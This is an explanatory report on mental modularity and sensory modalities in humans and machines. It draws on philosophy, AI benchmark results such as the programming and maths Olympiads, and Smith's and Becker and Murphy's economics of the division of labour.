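# Specialised modules and new senses in AI: could machines have mental capacities that humans lack?

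## What are mental modules and sensory modalities?

The human mind uses different parts for some of its jobs. A stroke can take away someone's ability to recognise faces without affecting their speech or reasoning. The senses are specialised too, and there are only a handful of them. The eye, for instance, responds only to light with wavelengths between roughly 400 and 700 nanometres. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for centuries about how many specialised parts a mind has. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) now also ask whether a machine could have specialised parts, or senses, that no human has.

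This report uses "module" to mean a specialised part of a mind and "sensory modality" to mean a sense. The term "module" has caused much confusion.

### Two meanings of "module"

People have listed the parts of the mind since antiquity. Aristotle's list included nutrition, perception and mind, and medieval lists included memory, will, judgment and imagination. These older faculties worked on any subject, so the same faculty of judgment dealt with both politics and geology. According to the entry on modularity in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the anatomist Franz Joseph Gall was probably the first to divide the mind by subject, at the end of the eighteenth century, with one faculty for music and another for mathematics. Gall also founded phrenology, the reading of character from the shape of the skull, and when phrenology fell into disrepute, so did the idea of subject-specific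 faculties.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the idea of mental modules in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He described a module as a mechanism that handles one kind of subject matter, is innate, has dedicated brain circuitry and shares little with the rest of the mind. He declined to give a strict definition and said that a system could be modular to a greater or lesser extent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains each of the nine features he listed, including speed, automatic operation and encapsulation. Modules are fast, which for Fodor means that they take half a second or less. For example, people who repeat speech aloud as they hear it lag only about a quarter of a second behind. Modules are also automatic, so a native speaker of English cannot choose to hear English as mere noise. Finally, they are "encapsulated", meaning that a module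 uses only its input and its own store of information, and cannot draw on what else the person knows.

Encapsulation is the feature that mattered most to Fodor, and the Müller-Lyer illusion shows it well. Two lines of equal length end in arrowheads, which point inward on one line and outward on the other, and one line looks longer. It still looks longer after you measure both lines and find them equal, because that knowledge does not reach the part of vision that judges length.

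Fodor thought that perception and language worked this way but reasoning did not. When people decide what to believe, anything they know might be relevant; a fact about botany can in principle bear on a question in astronomy. A sealed-off mechanism could not make such connections, so he thought that reasoning depended on something more general.

Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, also wanted to count central parts of the mind as modules, so they needed a looser definition. Barrett and Kurzban (2006) carefully set one out in *Modularity in Cognition*. They argue against defining modules by a checklist of features. Biologists treat skin, the liver and the aorta as distinct parts because each does a distinct job, even though no list of structural features covers all three. On this view, modules are mechanisms that specialise in processing certain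 kinds of information in certain ways, and whether a given module is also fast, automatic or encapsulated must be determined case by case.

For Barrett and Kurzban, a mental module need not be strongly innate or confined to one place in the brain, though people often assume both. Reading is too recent for natural selection to have built a module for it, but they find it plausible that years of practice split off a dedicated reading system from an older one for recognising objects. They also compare the brain to the inside of a stereo, where wires with different functions cross and overlap. Cutting out a three-inch square would probably damage several functions, even though each wire has its own.

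Critics have complained, with some justification, that this loose notion of a module applies to everything. Working memory, the short-term store in which people hold a phone number or a half-finished sum, can hold almost any content, so it looks like a general system. Barrett and Kurzban nonetheless think it fits their account, since the leading theory splits it into specialised subsystems for images and for sounds, plus one that ties information together. Pietraszewski and Wertz (2021), in *Why Evolutionary Psychology Should Abandon Modularity*, go further and argue that Fodor and the evolutionary psychologists were never discussing the same thing. As they read him, Fodor was describing what lies outside the control of a central self, the "I" that decides and pays attention, while evolutionary psychologists were describing mechanisms at a level where there is no central self. They recommend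 that people stop using the word "module" without qualification.

This report uses "module" to mean a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information or computation, whether or not it is innate or sits in one place. This is Barrett and Kurzban's sense, except that they define a mechanism's function as what it evolved to do. Machines have no evolutionary history, so the function of a machine's part has to come from what its designers intended or what its training favoured.

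The looser sense also needs a test, or it will cover anything. Neurologists have long used selective damage as a test. Some patients can no longer recognise faces, others lose colour vision, and others can no longer see motion, while their other mental abilities remain largely intact. "Functional specialisation" is the degree to which different parts of a system do different jobs, so that damage to one part impairs one kind of task and spares others. The location of brain activity is weaker evidence of specialisation. The brain's fusiform face area responds to faces, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it also becomes active when people look at cars and birds.

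### Sensors, input channels and senses

A sense is much more than a detector. A sensor is a device that turns physical energy into a signal that a later process can use. The light-sensitive cells of the retina and the chip in a camera are both sensors. An input channel is any route by which data about the world enters a system. Eyes and radio receivers are input channels, and so is a file of DNA sequence, although opening a file is nothing like seeing or hearing.

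A sensory modality is an input channel together with the layers of processing that extract stable features from it. A webcam that only saves its pictures to a disk has a sensor and a channel but no modality. Modules are usually smaller than modalities. Human vision, for example, includes separate modules for colour, shape and faces.

The most important account of modalities for the question about machines is Yudkowsky (2002), *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was trying to work out what a general AI would need, and he used human vision as his model of a sense. Vision starts with about 100 million rods and 5 million cones, the light-sensitive cells of the retina. The optic nerve has only about a million fibres, so a good deal of processing happens before any signal reaches the brain. An early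 layer of the retina turns raw brightness into local contrast, the difference between a spot and its surroundings. Later retinal cells respond to edges, or to movement in a particular direction. The primary visual cortex picks out orientation, motion, colour and depth. From there, one stream of processing helps recognise objects and another helps work out where things are.

Yudkowsky calls these stages feature detectors. He points out that their order matters because each layer works on what the layer below has extracted. A corner detector is simple to build if edge detectors exist, but hopelessly complicated if it has to start from raw brightness. Such a system could also have evolved in this order, since the first layer was useful before the second existed. He also makes the bolder claim that the layers must run in reverse to produce mental imagery, but concedes that the neuroscience of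 the day was compatible with this but did not include it.

Yudkowsky prefers to explain a modality's layers as dealing mainly with invariants, rather than as recording the regularities of the environment. An invariant is a property that stays the same when the raw signal changes. If you tip a chess pawn slightly to one side, the whole pattern of light on the retina changes, but you see the same pawn at a new angle.

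His main example is colour constancy, the fact that a blue cup looks blue at noon and at sunset. He takes the argument from the psychologist Roger Shepard. At each wavelength λ, the light that reaches the eye from a surface is

E(λ) × S(λ),

where E is the light falling on the surface and S is the fraction that the surface reflects. Only S belongs to the cup. A reddish object in bluish light can send the eye the same mixture as a bluish object in reddish light, so to recover the object's own colour the visual system has to discount the lighting somehow.

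If daylight could vary in any way at all, this would be hopeless. It turns out to vary in very few ways. Deane Judd and colleagues (1964) measured the spectrum of natural light under 622 different conditions of weather and time of day, and found that the variation comes down to three degrees of freedom. Three numbers, in other words, are enough to describe the lighting:

E(λ) ≈ a·E₁(λ) + b·E₂(λ) + c·E₃(λ).

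Here E₁, E₂ and E₃ are fixed curves, and only a, b and c change from one occasion to the next. The three kinds of variation have recognisable physical causes. One is in the amount of light. Another is in the balance between yellow and blue, which depends on whether the surface is in direct sun or in shade lit only by blue sky. The third is in the balance between red and green, which depends on the height of the sun and the water vapour in the air.

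The human eye has three colour channels, which Shepard argues is exactly the number it needs to compensate for three unknowns in the lighting and so keep a surface looking the same colour from one hour to the next. The reflectances of natural surfaces vary along five to seven dimensions, so an eye would need more than three channels to tell all of them apart, and people do see some physically different surfaces as the same colour.

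This result may be too neat. Most mammals have two types of cone and many birds have four, though they all live under the same daylight, so daylight cannot be the only thing that determines the number. Human colour constancy is also imperfect. But Yudkowsky's general point does not depend on the exact number of cone types. Anyone designing a new sense can apply it by first asking which things the sense should treat as the same, however different they look in the raw data.

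It also implies that a sense must be selective. Beyond the rods and cones, human vision works only on the kind of orderly scene usually found in the world, and it can do little with random dots. Yudkowsky thought that a modality that handled every possible input equally well would probably be extracting the wrong information. He also distinguished perceiving from classifying, though he allowed that the two overlap. A modality lets us see a pawn from two angles as the same pawn, while concepts let us see two butterflies as members of one category.

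### Parts of an artificial mind

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of a very large number of simple units in layers. Each unit passes a number to units in the next layer. The strengths of the connections between units start out random, and a training procedure adjusts them a little at a time, over a huge number of examples, to improve the network's outputs.

The units are called neurons after brain cells, which they resemble only loosely. An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results, and applies a simple rule to the total, such as "output zero if it is negative". A single neuron sometimes responds to something a person can name, such as a curve or a topic, but often it responds to several unrelated things.

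A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text. ChatGPT and Claude run on language models trained further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Many such models now also take in images and sound.

Before a language model processes text, a separate program cuts the text into tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a punctuation mark, and replaces each with a number. The model uses this sequence of numbers, rather than individual letters, to predict the next number. Similar methods can turn patches of an image or stretches of DNA into sequences that a network can process, which is one reason giving a machine a new input channel can be fairly easy.

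Ablation is the machine counterpart of brain damage. A researcher switches off part of a network, or replaces its output with something uninformative such as its average value, then checks which abilities suffer. The reasoning is the same as with patients and has the same pitfalls. If removing some neurons ruins a model's arithmetic but leaves its grammar intact, those neurons may specialise in arithmetic, or arithmetic may be a more fragile skill that suffers first whichever neurons are removed. The case for specialisation is much stronger if removing a different set of neurons ruins grammar and spares arithmetic. Finding no effect is also ambiguous, because other parts of the network may be able to compensate. Unlike neurologists studying strokes, however, experimenters can undo an ablation and repeat it thousands of times.

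### How the question arose

Yudkowsky wrote his paper in 2002, and it appeared in print in 2007. Near the end he lists advantages that minds in general could have over human ones. They include "new sensory modalities", the ability to add hardware and the ability to improve one's own design. His example of a new modality is a sense for program code, which he elsewhere calls a "codic cortex".

Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the University of Helsinki, took up the idea in a broader survey. When Sotala posted a draft for comment, titled *Relative advantages of uploads, artificial general intelligences, and other digital minds*, one reader suggested including entirely new senses and pointed to Yudkowsky's code modality. The published version, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012), has a section on designing new mental modules. There, Sotala uses "module"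 in Barrett and Kurzban's sense, argues that specialised modules are more effective than general-purpose ones, and treats a new sensory modality as a special case of a new module.

That last step linked the question of how many specialised parts a mind can have to the previously separate question of what it can sense. Modules and senses don't correspond exactly, since a full sense like vision contains several modules. The link is still useful because it places the difficulty in processing the input, as attaching a sensor does not by itself add a module.

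Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, put the question in its most general form in *Superintelligence* (2014). He noted that people have a talent for interpreting visual scenes, and asked which other talents of that kind are possible but absent in humans. All three authors had to argue mainly from psychology, neuroscience and computer science, because there was not yet any general-purpose AI to examine.

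## Why might many specialised modules beat one general learner?

Sotala's case for designing new mental modules takes up only about a page of his 2012 paper. He imagines a mind that can do all sorts of things, and does them well because it can build a specialised module for each. This is different from claiming that a specialised system beats a general one. If a chess program beats a chatbot, that shows the program is better at chess, but not whether the chatbot would play better with a chess module inside it.

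People often confuse the two claims, partly because "specialised" can describe either what a system is for or how it is built. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, use the first sense and call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. A large company that sells a single service is specialised in this sense, even though it employs both accountants and salespeople.

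### Sotala's argument

Sotala starts by arguing that a problem, in the general case, has infinitely many possible solutions, too many for a general-purpose method to search. Even a small finite problem can have too many to check. A robot that chooses one of ten actions at each of twenty steps has 10²⁰ possible plans, and a computer that checked a billion plans a second would need more than three thousand years to check them all.

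Sotala relies on John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, who argued in 1992 that a system needs the right predispositions for processing the information in a domain, because otherwise it has too many possibilities to search. A child learning to speak, for instance, hears sentences that would fit endless different grammars, and has to favour some grammars from the start. Sotala extends this argument from minds shaped by natural selection, which Tooby and Cosmides were writing about, to minds that could design their own predispositions.

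He finds a parallel in computer science, where many problems are intractable in general but have fast solutions in special cases. For example, nobody knows a fast method for finding the shortest route through a set of towns that works on every map, but if the towns all lie on a circle, the shortest route follows the circle.

An efficient solution, Sotala adds, exploits whatever regularities the problem has, as colour vision does with the few ways in which daylight varies.

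Sotala concludes from these premises that a mind that can modify itself and design modules for particular tasks might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even without better hardware. People can't install a new module whenever they meet a new kind of problem, though years of practice may build something similar.

Sotala also considers the module that makes other modules especially valuable. A better face-recognition module improves only face recognition, but a better module-maker improves every module it makes from then on, possibly including its own replacement. He therefore expects improvements to it to have a disproportionate effect. This does not guarantee runaway growth, since each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

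The argument is weakest where it moves from predispositions to modules. A system needs some bias towards the right solutions, but a broad bias might help with nearly everything, and the system could learn the rest from data. Sotala's premises don't rule out a single learner that discovers the regularities of each domain.

### What the No Free Lunch theorem proves

A famous mathematical result seems to rule out such a learner. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Wolpert and Macready (1997) studied algorithms that search a finite set of options for a good one. Each option has a score, and a "problem" is one way of assigning scores to options. The algorithm tries options one at a time, never repeats one, and can use the scores it has seen to choose what to try next. Its performance is measured only by those scores, not by how much computing time it uses.

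Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the theorem in this form. For any two algorithms a and b, any number of tries m, any performance measure c and any value k,

Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, a))) = Σ_f δ(k, c(Y(f, m, b))).

The sum runs over every possible problem f, and Y(f, m, a) is the list of scores that algorithm a gets in its first m tries on f. The symbol δ equals 1 if the algorithm's performance is k, and 0 otherwise, so each side counts the problems on which an algorithm performs at level k. Because the counts match at every level, every algorithm, including one that picks at random, has the same average performance over all possible problems.

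Suppose each of four closed boxes either holds a coin or is empty, which makes 16 possible arrangements. Whatever order you open the boxes in, you find your first coin on the first try in 8 arrangements, on the second in 4, on the third in 2 and on the fourth in 1. The remaining arrangement has no coins. So no strategy does better than any other unless you know something about who filled the boxes.

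In practice we usually do know something about the problem. Igel and Toussaint explain that the theorem holds for a narrower set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the scores among the options in any of them always gives another problem in the set. Sets of real problems rarely meet this condition. A cake baked at 181 degrees comes out much like one baked at 180, but if the results were randomly shuffled among the temperatures, those at neighbouring temperatures would be unrelated. They also show that the theorem fails for any set of problems in which the scores of neighbouring options can't differ by the largest possible amount.

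Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, agrees that the theorems do not imply that we should treat all problems as equally likely. But he points out that knowing that some problems are more likely than others is not enough to choose an algorithm. An algorithm does well to the extent that it suits the problems it meets, so choosing one requires an assumption about what those problems are.

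So every successful learner depends on assumptions. The theorem doesn't determine how broad those assumptions can be, and Sotala's argument depends on that. If one assumption held across language, vision and chemistry, one learner could use it in all three.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, propose simplicity as that assumption. They measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Almost all possible data are complex by this measure, since at most one in 512 strings of bits has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself. Real datasets are much simpler. Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on a range of them and could use the networks to compress the correct labels far below their original size.

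Researchers also rearranged tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks learned from the tables even though the data had no spatial structure. Even language models with random, untrained connections assigned higher probabilities to simple sequences than to complicated ones.

A preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about the world, as Wolpert would point out, but it is a very broad one, and the evidence suggests that it often holds. The experiments undermine the idea that every domain needs its own learner, though they don't show that a network built for images would match the best method built for tables.

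### Limited resources

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) uses the theorem to attack a popular goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which people often define as AI that can do whatever a human can. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that no single algorithm works best on every problem, so nobody can build an AI that is good at everything. Separately, they reject definitions based on human abilities because they think humans are not general either.

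The paper then restates the theorem in terms of energy. If a system has a fixed amount of energy B and divides it equally among n tasks, each task gets B/n, which approaches zero as n grows. A system that concentrates on a few tasks should therefore do better at them.

The No Free Lunch theorem doesn't consider how much computation a system uses, so it would hold even with unlimited energy. The separate argument from limited resources is more relevant to real machines, whose computation and energy are limited, but it assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others. Learning one task can make another easier, as when someone who knows Spanish needs less time to learn Portuguese. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure. It can also worsen performance, which researchers call negative transfer, when the tasks compete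 for the same part of a network or require opposite changes to its connections.

Pooling can help even when the tasks seem unrelated. Suppose you measure a wheat harvest, the brightness of a star and the height of a child, each with a random error of the same known size. The statistician Charles Stein discovered that with three or more such quantities, adjusting the estimates together can give a lower total expected squared error than taking each measurement at face value, although an individual estimate may get worse.

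El-Mhamdi and colleagues prefer specialised systems, although they cite Stein's paradox as a theoretical reason to train one general system on all sorts of data. They give two reasons why the paradox is not decisive. First, it does not account for the amount of computation required, which may be much greater for the general system. Second, it assumes that all the data are safe to learn from, when in practice a malicious user can corrupt a shared pool.

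Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that people should use one AI to fold proteins and a different one to fold laundry, but they allow that a general system might match the protein specialist if it developed specialised parts of its own. Their example is a network, now called a mixture of experts, that sends each piece of input to a few of its many sub-networks. Their argument against general systems therefore becomes an argument for general systems with specialised parts, which is close to what Sotala had in mind.

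Kilov (2026) argues in *Emergence is Overrated* that a system of millions of specialised modules could count as generally intelligent even if no unifying principles connected them. He calls such a system an "archipelago of experts". In his view, harder tasks leave less room for error, so the mental structures that handle them have to become more specialised. A corkscrew, for example, opens a bottle of wine better than a pocketknife does but is useless for almost anything else.

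Kilov's evidence, which comes from human experts, also shows a drawback of specialisation. Radiologists, who search images for a living, were no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. When experimenters made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge, the strongest players had the most trouble adapting. If artificial modules behave like human expertise, a mind made of them would be excellent at familiar tasks but could be surprisingly bad at slightly different ones. It would also need a way to detect when a task had changed and switch to a different module.

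### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known case against designing specialised parts is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Sutton concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of more computation win in the end, by a large margin. He argues that researchers tend to plan as if their computers will stay the same, so they build in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but progress levels off while computation keeps getting cheaper, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs.

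Many researchers had tried to give computers a human understanding of chess, but the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, in 1997 relied on massive search. Twenty years later, search also succeeded in Go, combined with learning from self-play. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Early computer vision programs looked for edges and other features chosen by researchers, but neural networks that learn what to look for have since replaced them.

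Sutton concludes that we should stop building in our own ideas about space, objects or other minds, and build in only the methods that can discover such things.

Sutton's lesson is about how people build a system, so it does not imply that general systems beat specialised ones. A general method such as search can produce a very narrow specialist. The machine that beat Kasparov, for example, could only play chess. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson because it is compatible with specialisation. They think engineers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how they fold, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins.

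The lesson counts against one version of Sotala's proposal, in which a mind works out the structure of a domain and writes a module by hand. It counts much less against a mind that produces its modules by search and learning. The distinction isn't sharp, however. Sutton himself notes that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. Convolution builds in the human knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears.

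### Contests in programming and mathematics

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) directly compares the two approaches in competitive programming, where contestants write programs to solve difficult puzzles. It covers three of the company's language models, all of which reason at length before answering. OpenAI built o1 for general use, then made a specialised version, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. A later model, o3, had more reinforcement learning but no procedure that people had designed for programming contests.

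The specialised version, o1-ioi, had two advantages over o1, extra training on programming problems and an elaborate procedure for choosing answers. The Olympiad divides each problem into subtasks, and o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for every subtask. The procedure ran them on test inputs the model had generated, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs, ranked the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit as human contestants.

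OpenAI measured what each step added in simulated contests from the website CodeForces, where a higher rating means a stronger competitor:

| System | Rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full selection procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, no hand-designed procedure | 2724 | 99.8th |

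At the Olympiad, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, in the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned about 156, so the selection procedure added nearly 60 points. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems under the same limit on submissions. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360, after writing only about 1,000 programs per problem.

Specialisation therefore helped a given model a great deal, but the next model overtook it without most of that help, much as Sutton would have predicted. The comparison is imperfect because o3 also had more training, and the version that took the Olympiad problems had seen more recent data. But o3 had learned to do part of what OpenAI's engineers had built by hand for o1-ioi. When an answer was hard to check, it often wrote a slow, simple program that was sure to be right and compared the results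 with those of its fast one.

Hand-built procedures can still make up for a weaker model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Like the method behind o1-ioi, theirs generated many programs, grouped them by behaviour, ranked the groups and took turns submitting from them.

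In 2024 Google DeepMind tested AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, two specialised systems, on the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searches for proofs in a formal language called Lean. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. But people had to translate the problems into formal language first, some solutions took up to three days, and neither system could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

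A year later DeepMind used a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, with a mode called Deep Think that explores several lines of reasoning at once. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, and scored 35 points within the 4.5-hour limit for human contestants.

However, Deep Think was partly specialised. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that DeepMind gave it extra training on mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions to other problems, and some hints about how to approach the Olympiad. AlphaProof was also partly general, since it combined a language model with a learning algorithm that had already mastered chess and Go. The Olympiad problems also differed between the two years. The clearest change was that DeepMind no longer needed a separate system for geometry,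 or a translator.

By July 2026 the maths Olympiad had become so easy for the best AI systems that it no longer separated them. A model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, was the first to score full marks, as Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect score. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved one. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026), the investor Deedy Das then gave the same problems to four other systems, and all four scored 42 out of 42. Three came from the general-purpose developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI, and the fourth from Axiom Math, a startup that specialises in mathematics.

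### Where specialised systems excel

Programming and mathematics both suit language models because people write problems and solutions down as text. Specialised systems have had some of their greatest successes in fields where the data are very different from text. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein. It set a new standard of accuracy with a design and training specific to that task. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a general system without specialised parts to do worse, but they do not test one against AlphaFold.

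A general system can also use a specialist model. For example, DeepMind has built a model that forecasts hurricanes. An assistant that ran this model whenever someone asked about a storm would, in effect, gain a specialised module without having to learn any meteorology.

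## What does the economics of the division of labour say about minds?

An assistant that passes a question about a storm to a weather model is dividing its labour, as a business does when it hires an accountant. Since the eighteenth century, economists have studied why dividing work raises output and what stops people from dividing it further. However, some of the reasons they give for specialising depend on facts about human workers, such as the years it takes to learn a trade.

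### The pin factory

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) with a chapter called *Of the Division of Labor*, and his main example was a pin factory. He thought an untrained man working alone could hardly make one pin in a day, and certainly not twenty. Pin-makers split the job into about eighteen operations, with one man drawing out the wire, another straightening it, another cutting it and another sharpening the point. Smith had seen a small, poorly equipped factory where ten men made about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. That is at least 240 times his estimate for a man working alone, though part of the gap comes from training and machinery, which the lone worker lacked.

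Smith gave three reasons for the gain: practice, less time lost in switching between jobs, and the invention of machines.

Adam Smith illustrated the effect of practice with nails. A blacksmith who had never made nails could make two or three hundred bad ones in a day. One who made them now and then could manage 800 to 1,000. Boys who had never done any other work made more than 2,300. Minds also improve with practice, but practising one skill takes time from others. A blacksmith who spends a year learning to make nails has a year less for horseshoes, and he can pass the skill to his apprentice only by teaching it slowly.

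Smith's argument is weaker when applied to machines, because engineers can train a neural network once and then copy it in minutes. If one network has room for both skills, every copy could be an expert in making both nails and pins. Engineers would still have reasons to build specialised machines if learning one skill left less room in the network for others, or if a small specialist cost less to run than a large all-rounder, but saving training time would matter much less.

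Smith argued that the division of labour also saves the time workers lose when they switch tasks. His example was a country weaver who also farms, and who has to walk between the loom and the field and then dawdles before settling to the new task. A mind avoids this delay if its modules all run at once, as sight and hearing do in people. In a computer, though, specialising can make switching slower. If the specialised programs don't all fit in working memory, the machine has to load each one before using it, whereas a single general network stays loaded.

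Smith's third source of gain is the hardest to find inside a mind. He thought that people who spend all day on one simple operation tend to discover easier ways of doing it. On early steam engines, a boy had to open and shut a valve each time the piston moved. One boy tied a string from the valve's handle to another part of the engine, so that the valve opened and shut by itself and he could go and play.

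The boy could do this because he understood the engine and wanted to be elsewhere. A module that detects edges has no such understanding. The nearest counterpart to the boy is a separate process that finds shortcuts for work that other parts repeat. Some programming languages have a simple version, a compiler that counts how often each piece of code runs and translates the pieces that run most often into faster instructions. Sotala's module-maker would be a much more capable version. Smith also thought that many improvements came from the people who built the machines rather than the workers who used them, and some from "philosophers", whose trade was to observe everything and who could therefore often combine ideas from distant subjects.

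### The extent of the market

Specialising is very productive, but the size of the market limits how far people can do it, as Smith explains in a later chapter, *That the Division of Labour is Limited by the Extent of the Market*. In the Scottish Highlands of his day, every farmer had to be his own butcher, baker and brewer. A full-time nail-maker could produce 300,000 nails a year, but in the remote Highlands he could not have sold even 1,000, which he could make in a day.

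The amount and variety of work a mind does correspond to the market in economics. Suppose a module takes a million units of computation to build and saves ten units each time the mind uses it. After 100,000 uses, it has saved as much computation as it took to build. A person who met a suitable problem once a day would need 274 years to use it that many times. If 100,000 copies of a machine shared the module and each met such a problem once a day, they would reach that total in a day. Natural selection also spreads the work of building a module across many users, because descendants inherit it, but only for problems that recur over many generations. Modules could therefore be worth building for a machine that serves millions of people, even for problems too rare to justify a human specialism, let alone a dedicated part of a human brain.

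The other limit on specialisation is computing power. A village with ten adults can't have eleven full-time trades, however much work there is, and a machine can't run more modules than its memory and processors can support. People can raise a machine's limit by adding hardware, which they can't do with a brain.

Smith also noticed that cheap transport enlarges a market. Six or eight men could sail as much cargo between London and Edinburgh as a hundred men could haul with fifty wagons and four hundred horses, so trades first subdivided along coasts and rivers. Similarly, a machine with a fast connection can use a module that runs on another computer, and many machines can share that module.

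### Comparative advantage

Smith thought that specialising creates most differences in skill. The economist David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage starts from differences that already exist. As El-Mhamdi and colleagues recount, Ricardo used the trade in cloth and wine between England and Portugal to explain why countries gain from specialising. His theory implies that a worker who is worse at everything can still be useful to one who is better at everything.

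Suppose a strong processor can analyse 10 images or 10 sound recordings in an hour, and a weak one can analyse 2 images or 8 recordings. If each spends half an hour on each job, together they analyse 6 images and 9 recordings. If the weak processor analyses only recordings, it completes 8, while the strong one can analyse 6 images in 36 minutes and 4 recordings in the remaining 24. The total is then 6 images and 12 recordings. They analyse three more recordings although neither processor has improved, because an image takes the strong processor as long as one recording but would take the weak one as long as four.

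The gain depends on the strong processor's time being scarce. If the owner could replace the weak processor with another strong one at the same price, there would be no reason to keep the weak one. A brain can't make a second visual cortex to do the work of a weaker area, so it has to use the parts it has, but a machine can often run another copy of its best module. Whether a module is worth keeping then depends on how much it achieves for the computing power it uses, so a less accurate module can still be worth keeping if it uses little.

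Comparative advantage helps to decide which existing module should do which job. But modules can be worth having even if none has a comparative advantage at the start, because identical parts can become different through training.

### When coordination costs set the limit

In *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, Becker and Murphy (1992) dispute the view, often accepted by economists since Smith, that market size is the main limit on specialisation. They ask why the several pin factories in Smith's England didn't combine and divide the work more finely, if a larger market always allowed more specialisation. Combining them may have cost more than it gained.

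Doctors are a clearer case. A large city has enough sick children for each paediatrician to specialise in a few diseases, but many paediatricians there have much the same skills. If they did specialise so narrowly, parents, who often don't know what is wrong with their child, would have to visit several of them to find out. A mind with many narrow modules has the same difficulty, because it must work out what kind of problem it has before it can choose a module.

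Coordination costs are the time, communication and error involved in dividing a job among specialists. For human workers, Becker and Murphy also include conflicts of interest. People in large teams have more reason to shirk, because each gets a smaller share of what the team produces. Someone whose task is essential can also withhold their work to demand a larger share.

Their model describes a good that requires a great many tasks, where the task with the lowest output limits the whole. All workers start with the same abilities. In a team of n workers, each takes 1/n of the tasks, so a larger team leaves each worker more time to learn and perform each one. Time spent learning a skill is worth more to someone who will use it for longer, and this is where the gain from specialising comes from. After subtracting coordination costs, output per worker is

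y = A·H^γ·n^θ − λ·n^β.

Here A stands for technology, H for general knowledge, and γ for how much that knowledge helps. The exponent θ determines how fast the gain from specialising grows with the size of the team. For the cost of coordination, λ sets the level and β determines how fast it grows. Becker and Murphy assume that β is greater than θ, so costs eventually overtake gains.

Setting H^γ to 1 gives a simpler version:

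y(n) = A·n^θ − λ·n^β.

Output per worker is highest where one more worker adds as much to costs as to gains. Setting the derivative to zero gives

n* = (θA / βλ)^(1/(β−θ)).

Suppose A = 1, θ = 0.5 and β = 1. The gain from specialising is then the square root of n, and the coordination cost per worker is λ times n. The table shows the effect of halving λ from 0.01 to 0.005.

| Cost level λ | Workers n | Gain | Coordination cost | Net output per worker |
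|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 2,500 (best) | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 2,500 | 50 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.005 | 10,000 (best) | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Halving the cost of coordination makes the best team four times as large and doubles what each worker produces. At the old cost, a team of 10,000 would spend its entire gain from specialisation on coordination. If the parts of a machine can communicate using fewer resources than the parts of a brain, then by the same reasoning the machine could make good use of many more modules.

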